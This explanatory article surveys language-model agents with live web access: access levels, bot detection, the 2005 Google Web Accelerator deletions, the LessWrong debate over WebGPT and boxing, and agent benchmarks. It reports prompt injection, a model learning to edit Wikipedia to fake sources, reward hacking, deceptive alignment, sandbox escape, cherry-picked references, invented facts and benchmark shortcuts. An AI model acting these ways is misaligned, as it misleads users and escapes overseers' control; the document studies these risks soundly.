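# The risks and benefits of giving language model agents live web access

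## What does it mean to give a language model live web access?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large collection of documents. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are products built around such models. Since 2021 developers have been connecting language models to the web, at first to look things up, and later to fill in forms, send messages and buy things on a person's behalf. People disagree about how safe this is for users and for strangers whose websites and accounts the program interacts with. Much of the disagreement depends on what the program can access.

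On its own, a language model cannot access the web or any other outside source. In *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, showed how easily users missed this. He gave ChatGPT four web addresses he had invented and asked for summaries. Without contacting any website, ChatGPT declined three of the requests, one because, it said, March 2023 was still in the future. For the fourth, it used only the words in the address to write a fluent summary of an article that had never existed.

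### From a model to an agent

A separate, ordinary program connects a language model to the web. Its developer writes a list of tools, functions such as "search the web" or "click here", and includes a description of each in the text that the model receives. When the model's output contains a request for one of these tools in the agreed format, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. This exchange is called a tool call. In WebGPT, a 2021 research system from OpenAI, the calls were short text commands such as "Search", "Find in page" and "Quote".

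A language model only produces text, so the surrounding program limits what it can do. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* shows how a developer can enable search with one line in the settings. The model can then search or not, depending on the prompt, but if the developer omits that line, it cannot search even when a user asks. Leaving out a tool is therefore a much firmer restriction than instructing the model not to use it, since the model's output may not comply with the instruction.

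An AI agent is a language model that makes tool calls in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until it stops. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes this loop for agents that use a browser. At each step, the model receives the current state of the browser and outputs one or more tool calls, which the surrounding program passes to software that operates the browser. The state can be the page's underlying structure as text, a screenshot, or both.

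### Booking a table

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a product that, as of autumn 2026, lets the model operate a browser on a remote computer through tool calls. A user could ask it to book a table for four on Friday at seven, for example.

The surrounding program first gives the model OpenAI's standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request. The model outputs a call to open the restaurant's website. By default, the user must approve any website that is new to the product, and once they do, the browser fetches the page. The program passes the page to the model, which outputs a click on the reservations link, then a party size, then a date. After each call, the program returns the current page, because any click can change it. If the seven o'clock slot is gone and the site offers 6:30 and 8:15, the model might output a question for the user or it might choose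 6:30, since the original request doesn't settle which it should do.

So far the agent has only looked. It now enters the user's name and telephone number, and clicking "Reserve" would send them. OpenAI places a confirmation step here, where the agent must wait for a person's approval. OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT to ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as confirming a booking. When the user approves, the browser submits the form and the restaurant's server stores the reservation. The model receives the resulting page, writes a short report and makes no further calls, which ends the loop.

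All of this is OpenAI's own account of how the product it sells should behave, and the company adds that its safeguards do not remove every risk. It is well established that agents can complete such tasks, at least on simple sites. Wang and colleagues asked seven browsing agents to book flights, shop and post in a forum on a website built for the test. All seven completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes.

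### Five levels of access

Live web access can include read access, which is permission to search and open pages, and write access, which is permission to submit forms, post, buy, send or change something on a website. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar distinction between "perception" tools and "action" tools. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from download counts. Action tools made up 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Most of this use was software work, such as editing files, and Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools after they were downloaded, so the figures are only a loose guide to what agents do on the web. However, Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a whole computer or browser. These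 tools make it hard to separate read access from write access, because an agent that can click a link can also click "Buy".

Products differ in how far across that line they go, and five levels cover most of them.

At level 1, the agent searches stored copies of pages that a company collected earlier. No request reaches the website, so the agent can change nothing there. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes such a service for businesses, schools and other organisations with strict rules about data. Pages may be old or missing, and material behind a login is often unavailable. OpenAI warns that stored pages can still contain malicious instructions. This is the problem of prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text placed in a page as if it came from its operator, the person or organisation that set it running.

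Level 2 is read-only access to live pages. Live web access begins at this level because the agent now requests current pages from real websites, though in principle it still changes nothing. In OpenAI's developer tools, a developer moves up from level 1 by changing one setting from "cached" to "live", which is the default. The developer can also limit the search to a list of up to 100 domains.

At level 3, the agent can fill in forms in a clean browser, one that is not signed in to any account. It can do whatever a site allows an anonymous visitor to do, such as send an enquiry or reserve a table. OpenAI's cloud browser began at this level. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's help page, it worked only on public pages, accepted no passwords and completed no payments. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the browser gained the ability to sign in shortly after OpenAI's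 documentation had ruled it out. It still starts without the user's cookies, saved passwords or open accounts, so it remains at level 3 on any site where the user has not signed in through it.

Level 4 is a browser logged in as the user. In a logged-in session, a website treats every request from the browser as coming from the account holder, so an agent can send mail, alter records, cancel a subscription, and change nearly anything else the account holder can. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes an extension that lets ChatGPT work in the user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where the user has already signed in. The cloud browser reaches the same level once the user types a password into its sign-in form. OpenAI says that the model cannot see the password, but the agent can still use the account, including in later tasks, until the session expires.

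Level 5 is a standing agent that runs unattended, with its own accounts or lasting access to its operator's. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described it as an agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. It can manage an inbox and a calendar, run programs, browse the web and write in chat applications such as WhatsApp. Some of these agents also have their own accounts. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents less than a week after one user's OpenClaw agent built it, though that figure counts registrations rather than separate running programs. What such an agent can change depends on the accounts and machine its operator has given it.

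The cloud browser can also keep working after the user closes the computer, but only on a task the user started, and it pauses when it needs confirmation. OpenClaw can start a task itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, rates browser agents as riskier than chatbots that only search, because browser agents can run in the background, start when an event triggers them, and carry out transactions directly.

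### What a website's owner can see

When a browser requests a page, the website receives an IP address, which identifies the connection the request came from and tells the site where to send the reply. If an agent runs in a remote browser, this is the address of the company's computer. If it runs in a browser on someone's laptop, it is the address of that person's home or office connection, as it would be if the person were browsing. The request also carries a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser, for instance as Chrome on Windows. Many agents run on the same underlying software as Chrome and send the same generic string. Wang and colleagues conclude that a site cannot tell a locally run agent from a human visitor by the IP address and user-agent string.

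Cookies are the third sign, and the most consequential for the user. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser and that the browser sends back with later requests. After a login, the cookie identifies those requests as the account holder's. Atlas, a browser that OpenAI offered until August 2026, had a setting that controlled whether its agent could use these cookies. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that an agent in logged-out mode used no existing cookies and logged in to accounts only with the user's specific approval.

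Site owners can also look for agents using scripts that read the screen size, time zone and similar details, which together form a browser fingerprint, and that record how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each of seven agents and compared them with 56 undergraduates on the same tasks. The browser fingerprints helped only a little because several agents shared the same one. Behaviour was more useful because some agents pasted text where a person would have typed it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse towards it. A classifier trained on these features detected all seven agents, whereas the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, detected one. The study used a test site and a small group of students, and the researchers expect that future agents may behave more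 like people.

An agent could also identify itself. Its developer can publish its user-agent string and IP address range, or have it sign its requests cryptographically using a scheme called Web Bot Auth. These measures are voluntary, and Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI.

### Why reading is not always harmless

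Browsers communicate with websites using a set of rules called HTTP, which defines several types of request. A GET request asks for a page, and a browser sends one whenever someone follows an ordinary link. A POST request sends data, usually the contents of a form. MDN's *HTTP request methods*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, states that GET requests should only retrieve data, while POST often changes something on the server. Allowing an agent to send only GET requests, the obvious way to make it read-only, works only on websites that follow this rule, and a website can break it.

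In May 2005 users of Backpack, an online organiser, reported that their pages were disappearing. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the blog of Backpack's makers, traced the losses to a new Google program that fetched the pages behind links in advance to make browsing feel faster. The program followed every link it found, including those labelled "delete this", and ignored the pop-up asking users to confirm. In the comments, one reader said he could not stay in his webmail because the program kept following the sign-out link, and another had lost sales leads from a company database. Others tested the program on their own administration pages and lost nothing. The comments leave little doubt that the damage happened, but they cannot show how common it was.

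The thread soon turned into an argument about fault. Several developers blamed the websites, arguing that a GET request that deletes something violates the standard. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the standard says "SHOULD NOT", which has its own formal definition. David Heinemeier Hansson, one of Backpack's developers, read that phrase as permission to depart from the rule for a good reason. Many developers thought they had a good reason because their delete links were behind a login, where they expected only people to click.

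That expectation explains why the accelerator did so much harm, since it ran in the user's own browser and was already signed in. An agent at level 4 is signed in too. But it follows only the links the model picks, and the model can read a label like "delete this", so mass deletion like that of 2005 is less likely. A clean browser, which isn't signed in, seldom shows a delete link. Still, "read only" describes the kind of request an agent sends, and the website determines what that request does. OpenAI acknowledged in 2021 that WebGPT could cause side effects by following links.

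Smaller effects are routine. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that servers may log a GET request or count it in their statistics. One developer in the 2005 thread had built systems that lock a record as soon as somebody opens it for editing, so a program that opened one just to look would lock everyone else out. Searching also sends the query to whoever runs the search engine, and OpenAI's offline search is partly meant to limit that traffic.

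### The products, 2021 to 2026

- 2021: Facebook's BlenderBot 2, a chatbot, wrote its own search queries and used the results in its replies. OpenAI's WebGPT searched through Microsoft's Bing, followed existing links and quoted what it found.
- 2023: Microsoft's Bing chatbot could summarise a page from a web address, but it worked from stored snapshots, as a Bing executive confirmed to Willison's readers in March. A few weeks later OpenAI began testing a version of ChatGPT that opened pages.
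- 2025: Agents began to operate browsers by clicking and typing. OpenAI released Operator and later merged it into *ChatGPT agent*, which worked from screenshots of a remote browser. Companies also began to sell whole browsers with an agent inside. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* lists Perplexity's Comet, The Browser Company's Dia and OpenAI's Atlas, which appeared in October, while Google and Microsoft added AI features to Chrome and Edge. OpenClaw followed in November.
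- 2026: In July OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, with the cloud browser and a new Chrome extension, and announced that Atlas would close on 9 August, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) argued that this was no retreat, since the browsing functions had moved into the desktop app and into the Chrome browser that people already use.

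## What did people first argue about letting language models online?

The dispute began in 2021 with WebGPT, an OpenAI research system that searched the web and quoted what it found. Its developers discussed the risks of live web access in three paragraphs of their paper. Over the following year, people on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is a main topic, argued about whether OpenAI should have built the system at all. Language models had hardly been online yet, so both sides reasoned from what GPT-3, the model WebGPT was built on, seemed able to do and what they expected of its successors.

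### OpenAI's case for WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues wanted to make a model's answers easier to check. Raters often cannot tell whether an answer is true without doing separate research, so the team trained the model to collect quotations from web pages that raters could compare with the answer. The model had live web access both during and after training.

As an example of what could go wrong, the paper describes how a model that can fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if the people whose browsing it learned to copy never did this, the model could learn it through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores the results of what the model tries and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model happened to edit Wikipedia this way and got a better score,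 training would probably make it do so more often.

Nakano and colleagues judged the actual risk to be very low, for two reasons. WebGPT could only search and follow existing links, so it had no direct way to edit anything. A capable enough system might turn these permissions into wider ones, but they thought WebGPT was far too weak for that. There was little evidence about this possibility, and their reference for it is a science fiction novel, *Crystal Society*. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that, based on its experience with GPT-3, the model did not appear "anywhere near capable enough" to exploit the side effects of following links.

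The paper offers this reassurance only for weak models. It argues that as models improve, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before connecting them to the web, even for training. It suggests tripwire tests, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave and alert the developer if it does. OpenAI added that it was working on internal safeguards.

This case concerns a model that deliberately exploits its access, and it applies less to accidents like those Google's accelerator caused in 2005. One LessWrong commenter warned that WebGPT could cause such accidents, saying he had learned from a bad experience what following a link can trigger. WebGPT had no command for logging in to a site, so it would rarely have encountered links that trigger such actions.

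### Mowshowitz's rule

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, was much harsher. He wrote that OpenAI was giving its AI internet access during training in a way already known to be exploitable. He called not doing this "rule number one" and thought that even people with no interest in AI safety should understand why. The rule comes from an older proposal called boxing, running a possibly dangerous AI on an isolated system so that it has few ways to affect the outside world.

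A commenter replied that connecting an advanced AI to the internet during training might well be a fatal mistake, but that there had to be a line between dangerous systems and safe ones. The commenter said that Mowshowitz's paragraph, taken literally, meant anyone thinking about AI should unplug their computer, whatever program it was running. The commenter added that OpenAI had explained why it thought WebGPT was on the safe side of the line, so it was wrong to write as if the company had taken no precautions.

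The same commenter offered Mowshowitz a better argument, based on the winner's curse. If several laboratories estimate the danger of the same project, and only those with low estimates go ahead, the project will tend to be carried out by whichever laboratory underestimated the danger most. Specialists may also weigh the harms and benefits to their own field and neglect those to everyone else. This argument is a reason to discount OpenAI's own assurance that WebGPT was safe, though it does not show that WebGPT was dangerous.

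Others doubted that anyone had ever followed the rule. In a thread asking whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 "out of the box", one participant concluded that the organisations likely to build advanced AI do not practise boxing.

### Habryka's objection

In 2022, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepted OpenAI's central point that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not risky at the model's level of ability at the time. He objected to where the work would lead. He described WebGPT as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet", which he thought was about the worst direction AI could take in terms of immediate risks. He expected the research to matter mainly by drawing other people into the same approach, and he named Adept, a start-up that seemed to be pursuing something similar.

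Habryka was worried about how WebGPT was trained, which he thought the phrase "out of the box" missed. The training strongly rewarded agency in a setting where actions could have permanent side effects and people could not supervise them well. It also taught the model to win human approval. He expected this kind of training to make models more strategic and harder to understand. It could also produce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal.

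Habryka's description fits WebGPT only partly. Nakano and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out of their main models, because it added little when the model already wrote up to 64 answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even the reinforcement learning used human ratings of answers or browsing, and did not reward the model for long-term effects on the internet. Habryka's view does get some support from Nakano and colleagues, who acknowledge that the training gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, and that there were early signs of this.

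### Hilton's reply

Jacob Hilton, a leader of the WebGPT project, said he had wanted to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models whose work people cannot easily check. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he presented work on truthful language models as practice for making much more capable AI behave as intended. He also discussed the concern that such work would encourage researchers to let AI out of the box, but he thought the argument for this concern was weak.

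He mainly argued that more capable models need less access to cause harm. Only severe restrictions would therefore make a meaningful difference, and these would hinder research to a degree that is hard to justify. He favoured assessing the risks conservatively before each project and monitoring the model. He saw a short-term advantage in research like WebGPT, because it would expose problems while little was at stake, give institutions practice in evaluating risk and set good precedents. If the concern later proved more serious, researchers could work on truthfulness with less interaction with the outside world.

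Hilton considered the counterargument that bad precedents could add to the danger if there is a period when AI can do serious damage but cannot yet escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. He did not find this persuasive but asked for a stronger version. He also described training models on tasks that require side effects in the real world as a bright line that developers should think carefully before crossing.

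Habryka accepted that looking for risky behaviour early was reasonable, provided that researchers used strong safeguards and made clear that this kind of work should soon stop. But he thought Hilton's main argument supported the opposite conclusion, because if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, that is a reason to restrict access severely. He replied that "boxing is costly" anyway. He also thought that partial restrictions would help somewhat, for instance by making it harder for a model to build an accurate picture of the world or learn to manipulate people. He knew of almost no other research that trained a model so directly on the internet, so researchers would have lost little by giving it up at the time.

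Hilton and Habryka therefore agreed that dangerous models would need less and less access. They disagreed about whether mild restrictions help at all and how much researchers should give up for severe ones.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano defended the project at greater length. He had a stake in it, since Nakano and colleagues thank him and Beth Barnes for suggesting it, and he had told the team early on that the argument that it was risky was very weak. He believed OpenAI would probably not have gone ahead if the arguments against WebGPT had been stronger, but he also said he feared the company would do risky things in other cases despite good arguments against them.

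Christiano's central argument was that a laboratory could get the same amount of useful work from a weaker model with more access or a smarter model with less. He preferred the weaker model because he thought most catastrophic risk came from making models smarter, especially models that deceive their trainers or pursue goals in ways people do not understand. He thought taking away the web would bring only "a tiny bit of safety" and make the model much less useful.

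He also thought that a norm of keeping models offline would create a false sense of security. A model smart enough to be dangerous with internet access would probably be dangerous without it, because developers would want to give it even more consequential powers, such as access to their internal systems and a role in improving AI. If a laboratory relied on isolation, a single leak could be catastrophic. He wrote that people should instead build AI that would not harm them when unsupervised, and that restricting its tools would do little to help.

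Christiano thought small failures could be useful. If a successor to WebGPT engaged in reward hacking, scoring well without doing what its developers wanted, researchers would learn a great deal from it, and it would do almost no direct harm. He would have seen the project very differently if it accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, since he estimated that the project took up 4–5% of OpenAI's research staff. Neither figure was measured, and they differed partly because Christiano counted only direct risk. He said that including indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money, would probably move his estimate towards the project's share of the company's work.

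Christiano thought the best argument against WebGPT was that a browsing model was a cool demonstration and might make interest in the field grow faster. He could imagine that this made publishing it harmful on balance, but he did not believe it had. He thought most acceleration came from profitable products and larger models. Habryka replied that WebGPT was close to being a commercial product and could greatly increase the economic returns from AI.

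Another participant challenged the trade-off, arguing that Christiano's comparison leaves out a model that is brilliant at its task but knows little else about the world. A laboratory might prefer such a model, and isolation helps to control what a model knows.

People also disagreed about whether laboratories planned to rely on isolation. Habryka believed they did, and quoted a statement from OpenAI that models doing safety research "don't need unrestricted access to the internet". Another commenter could not think of anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing. That commenter read the statement as a plan to isolate models during training so that they would turn out well, rather than to contain a model that was already hostile.

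### Facebook's earlier work

Habryka's argument depended partly on WebGPT leading others to give models web access. One commenter pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a paper six months earlier on a language model with search access. The commenter reasoned that if OpenAI was following Facebook, this was some evidence that WebGPT had not accelerated the field, but still found the general practice terrifying.

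Someone replied that Facebook's system was much more limited than WebGPT because it could not click on links or start new searches based on what it found. Facebook's paper therefore shows that OpenAI did not introduce search to language models, but it is weaker evidence about who made browsing in a loop attractive. Nakano and colleagues also cite research from 2017 and 2018 that trained programs to control web browsers, partly through reinforcement learning, so the general idea is older than both systems.

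### Is access harmful now?

The participants were arguing about at least three different claims, and evidence for one may say little about the others. The most immediate claim can be put like this:

1. An AI system causes harm online if it can change something there and uses that ability badly, on purpose or by mistake.
2. This system can change something online.
3. The model is capable or careless enough to use that ability badly.
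4. Therefore, giving this system access is harmful now.

OpenAI rejected premise 3 but accepted a weak form of premise 2, because following links can have side effects. Habryka agreed with OpenAI about GPT-3. Mowshowitz's rule doesn't depend on premise 3, since it applies to an AI of any ability.

The word "now" limits the conclusion to a particular model with a particular level of access. WebGPT could only read, so even if OpenAI was right about it, the conclusion may not hold for a much stronger agent in a logged-in browser. If agents cause damage during ordinary tasks that their operators didn't ask for, that would support the claim for those agents. Heavy use with little damage would count against it, as would evidence that people would have caused the same damage without an agent.

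### Does access set a harmful direction?

Habryka's claim concerns later systems:

1. Rewarding a model for what it does on the live web teaches it to pursue goals through actions that have lasting effects and that people cannot fully supervise.
2. A successful system encourages other developers to do the same.
3. Models trained in this way become more capable faster than their safeguards improve.
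4. Therefore, even a harmless early system makes serious harm more likely later.

The strongest support for premise 1 would be evidence that models learn in training to get around restrictions to score better. Willison (2026) suspects that something in training was key to OpenAI's accidental attack that year on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If models trained without the live web behaved the same way, web access would be a less likely cause.

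The spread of browsing agents since 2021 is weak evidence for premise 2, because developers might have built them without WebGPT. That some agents can book tables also does not prove that developers crossed Hilton's bright line, since a developer can train such an agent on an imitation website. On premise 3, Hilton and Christiano predicted that early, minor failures would teach developers to prevent serious ones. If developers saw such failures and changed little in response, that would support Habryka's position.

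### Does keeping models offline buy safety?

Mowshowitz and Habryka both favoured keeping models away from the internet. The case for doing so needs more than the danger of access:

1. For some time, models will be able to do serious damage through the web but unable to break out of an isolated system.
2. During that time, isolation will prevent damage that the models could not do by other means.
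3. Developers will maintain the isolation, and will not make up for the lost usefulness by building smarter models.
4. Therefore, keeping models offline buys safety.

Hilton doubted that premise 1 gave much reason for concern about precedents, while Christiano mainly attacked premises 2 and 3. One LessWrong commenter who supported isolation thought it was widely accepted that it could not contain steadily improving AI for long, but hoped that doing it well might gain a few months or even years.

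Serious incidents that depended on a connection the developer could have withheld would support the argument, while serious damage done through a company's internal systems, without using the web, would support Christiano. An escape from a sandbox is harder to interpret. It would show that the isolation had failed, but if the model did harm only after reaching the internet, it would also show that the connection mattered. Developers now routinely connect their models to the web, so the most useful evidence would come from comparing the same model with and without access.

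## What do people gain when an agent can use the live web?

People hope for four benefits from giving agents web access: accurate, current answers; research across many pages; errands such as bookings and purchases; and help for people who find websites hard to use. The benefits get harder to measure in roughly that order, because it is easier to mark an answer right or wrong than to show that an agent made somebody's day easier. Researchers have already compared the same models with and without web access, but to measure accuracy rather than harm.

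### Current answers that people can check

In 2021 Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT on questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time over those written by people using the same text-based browser, and 69% of the time over the forum's highest-voted answers. They also tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time, since a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true.

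WebGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA but lower than people. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from web access, because WebGPT was also trained on human demonstrations and ratings, unlike the GPT-3 models in the comparison.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) better isolates the effect of web access. Annotators wrote its 335 questions, each of which depended on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, all 11 models answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly. With tools for searching, opening pages and running code, they scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4), averaged over four attempts. A separate group of people, who had to search for at least two hours before giving up on a question, solved 31%.

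The researchers chose questions that the models could not have learned about in training, so the gain on ordinary questions is probably smaller. On older tests, the gain varied a lot. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions from 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points from tools, while MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% from memory and gained 28.5 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has difficult academic questions, three models gained only 5.8 to 9 points. These figures count a question as answered if any of four attempts was right, so they are higher than an average across attempts. Web access seems to help most when a model lacks a fact, and less when the hard part is reasoning from the facts.

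Links also let the user open the sources and check the answer. Accuracy scores don't measure this benefit, and links only help if the linked pages support what the model wrote.

### Research across many pages

*LiveBrowseComp* also tests research, since its questions require a model to combine clues from several pages. It excludes any question that one of three annotators could solve within half an hour. Models that score 28% to 43% on such questions are useful to someone who would otherwise spend an afternoon searching, provided that person can tell which answers are right.

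The same researchers traced each search query to its origin and found that more than half came from the model's own guesses rather than from anything it had read. The models were often searching to confirm those guesses. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the four models they examined used it less than a third of the time.

This habit can make search harmful. In one experiment, six models searched a stored collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answers. The models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% with it, because the useless results led them away from answers they would have got right from memory. The experiment is artificial, since the live web usually contains the evidence somewhere, but an ordinary search can also return only irrelevant pages, and a user might not notice.

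In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied a related weakness using copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and Wikipedia. In their tasks, the first page an agent sees often suggests the wrong decision. For example, a refund request might look fraudulent until the agent reads the order history. On the shop tasks, the eight models visited between 27% and 51% of the pages they needed. Prompts that mentioned what to check raised this by 16 percentage points on average, so the agents could reach the evidence but often didn't look for it.

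Sakib and colleagues found that agents also invented facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs, including references to pages they had never opened. Correct conclusions did not always rest on sound research either. On the forum tasks, Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7% for its decisions and 30.3% for its reasons, although some cautious alternatives to the best decision earned most of the decision credit. Anyone who plans to rely on an agent's report needs to open at least the important sources, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

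### Forms, bookings and purchases

Wang and colleagues found that agents can handle short errands on a simple test site. Longer errands are much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a set of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain, and some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user before submitting anything.

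Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Leading agents complete roughly 80% of OSWorld's original tasks, which take a person about two minutes. Within the new set, agents also did worse on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed a task that takes longer than 163 minutes.

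The agents rarely had trouble clicking or typing, but they forgot conditions the user had set, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Less than 7% of their effort went into fixing their own mistakes. These failures can be hard for a user to spot, because a form with one wrong figure can look finished.

### Why is the partial score so much higher?

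For each task, *OSWorld 2.0* compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 on average, and gives the task a score *s* between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the same benchmark, sets out how the two totals follow from the scores of *N* tasks:

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks where s = 1) / N

An expense claim that is correct except for the amount might add 0.9 to the partial-score total and nothing to the count of tasks with full marks. Opus 4.8 got full marks on 20.6% of tasks and a partial score of 54.8% overall, so it must have averaged about 0.43 on the other tasks.

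Long tasks widen the gap between an agent's partial score and its rate of full completion because they give it more chances to make a mistake. If a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, its expected partial score is 95%, but it will pass all 27 only about a quarter of the time. Real checkpoints are not independent, since one misread receipt can make an agent fail several, but the general effect is the same.

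Whether partial credit or full completion is the more useful score depends on the task. A half-finished literature search may still be useful, but a half-finished visa application is worth much less, and the user may be worse off than before if the agent has already submitted it. Full completion is the better guide for errands that end with a submission or a payment. The choice of score can also change how models compare. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5.

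Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the benchmark has the same name. For example, *RSIAgent* reports results on an 82-task subset of a later release.

### Newer agents and real websites

More capable models have come out since then. ShellBench, a later benchmark, tests agents on personal tasks in an environment that contains emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes results for leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers ran every task three times. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

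Requiring three successes in a row is demanding, since an agent with an independent 75% chance of success on each attempt would manage it only 42% of the time. The rule suits errands that people repeat and want to stop checking, such as paying bills. About 10% of the attempts that broadly produced the right result also broke at least one safety requirement, so some of the "successes" would have left the user worse off.

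Both benchmarks use controlled environments. OSWorld 2.0 uses its own versions of 31 web services because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and can't be reset to the same state for every test. An agent on the live web has to deal with changing layouts and blocking, so its success rate could be lower. Live tests have problems too. *LiveBrowseComp* cites a finding from Online-Mind2Web, an evaluation on live websites, that agents tend to take shortcuts, such as using an outside search engine instead of the site they were supposed to operate.

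*Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026) mostly scores AI products on their documentation rather than on their success on real websites. Staff at Decodo, the web-scraping company that published the report, gave 45 products up to two points for each of ten capabilities, according to how clearly the maker's documentation described them. They then deducted points where their own tests contradicted the claims. In a September 2026 TechRadar article, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, Hale (2026), though, took the report as evidence that agents still browse poorly by themselves.

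Buying things got the lowest average, 0.43 out of 2, which shows that few companies clearly state that their agent can complete a purchase. The score is weak evidence of how often agents succeed when they try. Only five products lost points in the hands-on tests. They included Devin, a coding agent with a browser, which completed two of ten tasks, and Fellou, which got stuck on complicated page layouts and could not get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. There were so few tests that Kazlauskas offers better evidence that documentation can mislead than of how reliable agents are in general.

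### Help for people who find websites hard to use

People who can't see a screen well, struggle to use a mouse or can't work out an unfamiliar form could tell an agent what they want in ordinary words. This may be the most valuable use of web access for them, but the success rates above are poor evidence either way.

Those rates could understate the benefit, because an agent that is slower than a practised user still helps someone who can't finish the form at all, or who would otherwise have to ask a relative and hand over a password. They could also overstate it, because a user who can't easily read the page will have trouble noticing when the agent enters the wrong date, and the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often guessed instead of asking. *OSWorld 2.0* mentions accessibility as one of the promises of such agents, but its tests used a simulated user and took skilled people's times as the standard.

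A more direct test would ask people with disabilities, or people with little computer experience, to do their own errands with and without an agent, and count how many they completed correctly and how often they needed someone else's help. Agents may also help these users indirectly. Stein lists a tool that lets an agent check any website for accessibility problems, which the site's owner could then fix for everyone. The agent would need to read pages but not to act in anyone's account.

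### What do people use agents for?

So far, people mostly use agents for programming. Of the agent tools that Stein collected, 67% were for software development and other IT work, and these accounted for 90% of downloads. Tools for finance and administration were also popular. The sample probably exaggerates the share of programming, because it comes from sites where programmers publish and download code. Someone who asks ChatGPT to book a table doesn't download anything, so they wouldn't appear in the sample.

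The other data Stein reviews are mixed. Programming made up 58% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models. A study of Perplexity's Comet browser found that productivity and learning were the main uses. Comet's users are closer to the people this question is about, but they chose an unusual browser and may not resemble people who find an agent already built into the browser they use.

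Stein also cites a survey of 306 people who deploy agents, which found that most deployments are for tasks with few steps. This fits results from OSWorld, where agents do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. People may have learned what agents are good at. Heavy use is some evidence of a benefit, since people tend to drop tools that waste their time, but downloads don't measure whether the tool worked.

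### Do agents save time?

*OSWorld 2.0* gives the time a person needs for each task, but this is not the time an agent would save, because the user still has to write the request, answer questions and check the result. If the agent fails, the user may have to work out what it has already changed and then redo the whole errand. A proper measurement would time people on the same errands with and without an agent, including the time they spend checking and repairing its work.

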